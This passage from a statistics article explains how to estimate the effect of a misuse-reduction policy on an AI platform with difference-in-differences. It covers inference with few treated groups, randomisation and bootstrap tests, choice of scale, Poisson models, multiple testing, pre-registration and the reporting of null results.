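| 4 | 10.5% | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| 26 | 4.1% | 6.6% | 10.2% |

With independent shocks, extending the study from four weeks to half a year on each side cuts the standard error by more than half. With a correlation of 0.8, it hardly helps, because 26 similar weeks contain little more information than a few. (In the four-week row, 0.8 does less damage than 0.5 because a very persistent shock affects the weeks on both sides of the start date and partly cancels.)

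### Clustering by rollout group

The usual remedy is to cluster the standard errors by rollout group. This allows all errors within a group to be correlated and estimates uncertainty from the variation between groups. Roth and colleagues recommend clustering at the level at which treatment was independently assigned. If a developer chose start dates by region, each region is one cluster, however many accounts it contains. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to these methods, therefore describes the number of clusters as even more important to report than the number of observations.

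Clustered standard errors become unreliable when the policy covers only a few groups. With one treated group, the regression fits that group's average change exactly, so the estimated policy effect includes any shock to the group. The group's leftover errors average to zero, and the formula therefore counts its noise as zero. According to *Cluster-Robust Inference*, the standard error can then easily be too small by a factor of five or more.

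Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated a simple comparison with 100 untreated units and no treatment effect. A test that should have found a false effect 5% of the time did so far more often:

| Treated units | False findings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 5 | 15% |

Adding comparison groups doesn't solve this, because the missing information is about the treated groups. Tests can also be unreliable when groups differ greatly in size. *Cluster-Robust Inference* describes simulations in which one cluster contained half of all observations, and tests at the 5% level gave false findings almost half the time, even with 201 clusters. A platform where one app has most of the traffic could have the same problem.

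The jackknife gives a more cautious standard error by re-estimating the effect without each group in turn and measuring how much the estimate changes. *Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) cites a result by the economist Bruce Hansen that a version of this method never understates the variance on average, however many groups are treated. But when only one group is treated, the estimate without it is zero by construction. The standard error is then at least as large as the effect, so no result can be significant.

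### Tests for a handful of groups

One option is to average the data by group and use stricter critical values. Roth and colleagues describe a method by Donald and Lang that uses a t-distribution with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are groups. An estimate must be 2.4 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level with eight groups, and 4.3 with four. With two groups, no degrees of freedom are left, so the test can't be run. The method assumes that shocks are normally distributed and equally variable in every group.

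The wild cluster bootstrap instead creates artificial data in which the policy has no effect:

1. Fit the regression with the policy effect fixed at zero, and save the errors.
2. For each group, toss a coin to decide whether to reverse the sign of all its errors.
3. Add these errors to the fitted rates and calculate the test statistic again.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial statistics that are larger than the real one.

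*Cluster-Robust Inference* recommends the method for almost routine use, but warns that it can fail badly when few groups are treated, usually by missing real effects. Alvarez and colleagues explain this by showing that, with many comparison groups and under some conditions, the method is equivalent to reversing the signs of the treated groups' individual estimates. Three treated groups allow 2³ = 8 sign patterns, and reversing all three signs gives an estimate of the same size as the real one, so the p-value can't be below 2/8 = 0.25. Statistical significance at the 5% level requires at least six treated groups, which allow a p-value as low as 2/64 ≈ 0.03.

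Randomisation inference compares the estimate with those that would result from assigning the policy's start dates to other groups. Suppose misuse changed by −3.0 and −2.5 in two regions under the policy, and by −1.0 and −0.5 in two others. The difference-in-differences is −2.0, the largest fall among the six ways to choose two regions out of four. The p-value is therefore 1/6, or about 0.17, the smallest possible with four regions.

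| Groups under the policy | Comparison groups | Possible allocations | Smallest p-value for a fall | Smallest p-value for a change in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 20 | 21 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

With a dozen groups, a staggered rollout has so many ways to assign the dates that the smallest possible p-value is no longer a practical limit. The test is exact if the company chose the dates at random, and its null hypothesis is that the policy had no effect in any group, rather than no effect on average. Roth and colleagues consider it a useful benchmark even without random dates, because the evidence for an effect is weak if a result isn't significant when the analyst treats the dates as random.

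Conley and Taber's 2011 method is a natural choice when a policy applies to only one or two groups and there are many comparison groups. It uses the changes in the comparison groups to estimate how much misuse fluctuates without the policy, and assumes that the treated group's shocks follow the same distribution. Suppose misuse in one region fell by 2.0 relative to the average change in 40 comparison regions. If only one of those 40 had a change that differed from their average by 2.0 or more, the p-value is 1/40, or 0.025. If the middle 95% of their changes were between 1.5 below and 1.8 above the average, the 95% confidence interval for the policy effect runs from −2.0 − 1.8 = −3.8 to −2.0 + 1.5 = −0.5.

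Small regions fluctuate more than large ones, so the method gives too many false findings when the treated region is unusually small and too few findings when it is unusually large. Alvarez and colleagues describe a refinement by Ferman and Pinto that rescales the comparison groups' errors to account for group size, but it needs many comparison groups.

The consumer app and the cloud resellers are only two groups, so the analyst has to rely on variation over time and compare the gap between them after the policy with the gaps in earlier periods. With twelve earlier four-week periods, the smallest possible p-value is 1/13, or about 0.08. The comparison is valid only if the gap fluctuated in the same way throughout, which is doubtful on a platform that launched several models in the meantime. The analyst could also treat the shocks as departures from parallel trends and put bounds on them.

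These methods rest on different assumptions, and we often can't tell from the data which ones hold. Alvarez and colleagues suggest reporting the p-values from every method whose assumptions seem reasonable. The largest p-value gives a conservative test as long as at least one of the methods is valid.

### Equal amounts or equal percentages

Even a precise estimate can depend on whether the analyst assumes equal absolute trends or equal percentage trends. In the first example, misuse fell from 12.0 to 9.0 in the consumer app and from 10.0 to 8.0 among the resellers' customers. Under equal absolute trends, the app's rate would have been 10.0 without the policy, so the estimated effect is −1.0. Under equal percentage trends, the rate would have been 9.6, so the estimated effect is −0.6.

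The two predictions differ by the initial gap between the groups multiplied by the comparison group's percentage change, which here is 2.0 × (−20%) = −0.4. They agree if both groups start at the same rate or if the comparison group's rate stays constant. Random assignment removes most of the problem because it makes the starting rates similar.

Otherwise, the choice between percentage and absolute trends should depend on what was changing the misuse rate. An influx of harmless conversations that increases both products' traffic by a quarter lowers both rates by 20%, which supports percentage trends. A detector that starts to flag one more harmless conversation per 10,000 raises both rates by the same amount, which supports absolute trends. When misuse is rare, however, absolute trends can produce negative predicted rates. If a category starts at 2.0 in the treated group and falls from 10.0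 to 7.0 in the comparison group, the predicted rate without the policy is −1.0.

Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, worked out when the scale of an individual outcome, such as the number of violations per account, doesn't matter. Let F be the share of accounts that would have at most y violations in a week without the policy. Parallel trends survives every change of scale that keeps the order of the values, such as taking square roots, exactly when this holds for every y:

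F(treated, after) − F(treated, before) = F(comparison, after) − F(comparison, before)

So the whole distribution must change in parallel, and not only the average. Roth and Sant'Anna show that this can happen in essentially three situations:

- The treated and comparison accounts have the same distribution in each period, as if chance had assigned them.
- Neither group's distribution changes over time.
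- Both groups are the same mixture of these two types. For example, half of the accounts in each product might belong to newcomers, who behave alike in both products but change over time, and half to established users, who differ between the products but don't change.

An analyst can show that the condition fails if it implies a negative share of accounts at some value of y. In Roth and Sant'Anna's example of American minimum wages, data from 2007 to 2015 implied a negative share of people earning about $5 to $7 an hour.

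The result doesn't determine which scale to use for the app and the resellers. A conversation either breaks the rules or doesn't, and for a yes-or-no outcome the condition is ordinary parallel trends in the misuse rate. That condition doesn't establish whether the two groups' rates would have fallen by the same percentage. The analyst has to argue for one scale, preferably before the rollout, or report both estimates.

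### Counts, logarithms and zeros

Percentage trends lead naturally to a Poisson regression, a model for counts:

log(expected violations) = log(conversations) + a(g) + b(t) + β × D(g,t)

The constants a(g) and b(t) now multiply the misuse rate instead of adding to it, and exp(β) − 1 is the policy's percentage effect. In the example, exp(β) = (9.0 / 12.0) / (8.0 / 10.0) = 0.94, a fall of 6%. The model takes the logarithm of the expected count, which is above zero, so it can include weeks with no recorded violations. *Effects of Price Regulations on Service Utilization and Public Insurance Costs* (2025) uses the model this way for counts such as preventable hospital stays.

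The counts don't have to follow a Poisson distribution for the estimate to be valid, but the default standard errors assume that they do. Those standard errors include only counting error, so in the opening example they would give 3.2% instead of 10.5%. A staggered rollout still needs a separate effect for each group and week.

Many researchers instead add 1 to each outcome and take the logarithm. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, show that the result then depends on the units whenever the treatment changes how often the outcome is zero. Suppose a policy lowers misuse from 1 to 0 per 10,000 conversations in one region and leaves it at 20 in another region of the same size. The average rate falls by 5%, but the average change in log(1 + rate) is −0.35, which looks like a fall of 29%. If the analyst measures the same rates per million, the change is −2.31, or an apparent fall of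 90%.

Chen and Roth replicated ten economics papers that used a similar transformation. In five of them, multiplying the outcome by 100 changed the estimated effect by more than 100%. They also prove that no other transformation can fix this, because when outcomes can be zero, no measure can at once be an average of individual effects, be independent of the units, and be computable from the data without further assumptions. Poisson regression estimates the percentage change in the average rate rather than an average of individual effects, and that change is usually what a developer wants to know.

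### Many categories, many weeks

If a developer tests 20 independent kinds of misuse at the 5% level and the policy affects none of them, there is a 64% chance of at least one significant result. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.0025. With a standard error of 10.5%, this correction reduces the chance of detecting a true 20% fall from about 48% to 13%. With four treated and four comparison groups, the smallest possible p-value in a randomisation test for a fall is 0.014, so no category could meet the corrected threshold. It is better to name one main outcome in advance and label the other categories as exploratory.

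Event studies have the same problem because they estimate a separate effect for each week. If twelve weekly estimates are independent, the chance that all twelve 95% intervals contain their true effects is only 54%. Roth and colleagues recommend simultaneous confidence bands, which have a 95% chance of covering the true effects in all the weeks together. For twelve independent estimates, these bands extend about 2.9 standard errors in each direction instead of 2.0. Jointly testing all the weeks before the policy is not a safe alternative when there are few groups. *Cluster-Robust Inference* reports that joint tests generally give even more false findings than single ones.

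### Fixing the analysis before the rollout

An analyst who can choose between two scales, three comparison groups and four time windows has 24 possible analyses, and one of them may well show a fall in misuse by chance. To remove that choice, a plan written before the rollout should name the main outcome, detector version, comparison group, time window, scale and method for calculating uncertainty. It should also set the end date, because an analyst who checks the results every week and stops at the first significant one will too often find an effect that isn't there.

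The company can test the plan on placebo dates in its old records. A sound test at the 5% level should find an effect for about 5% of them. *Cluster-Robust Inference* cites several studies that did this with American earnings data and found far more false effects when they didn't cluster by state. The spread of the placebo estimates also gives the company a realistic standard error. If that error is 10.5%, the company knows before the rollout that it will probably miss a 20% fall, and it can add groups or lengthen the rollout.

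### Reporting a result that is not significant

Suppose the estimated effect is a 3% fall in violations, with a standard error of 10.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 24% fall to an 18% rise. If there would have been 1,000 violations a week without the policy, the policy could have prevented up to about 240 a week or added up to about 180. Reporting this range is more informative than saying "the policy had no significant effect", which is true but could easily mislead readers into thinking that the policy had failed. When there are few groups, the interval should come from a method designed for that case.

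To show that a policy made no useful difference, the company must first decide the smallest fall in misuse that would matter. If that is 10%, the interval above is inconclusive. With a standard error of 3%, the same estimate would give an interval from a fall of 9% to a rise of 3%, which rules out a fall of 10% or more.

The company should also publish its results whether or not they are significant. Suppose many policies each reduce misuse by 20%, and every study has a standard error of 10.5 percentage points, so only estimated reductions of about 21% or more are significant. If companies publish only the significant reductions, the published figures will average about 29%, almost 1.5 times the true effect.
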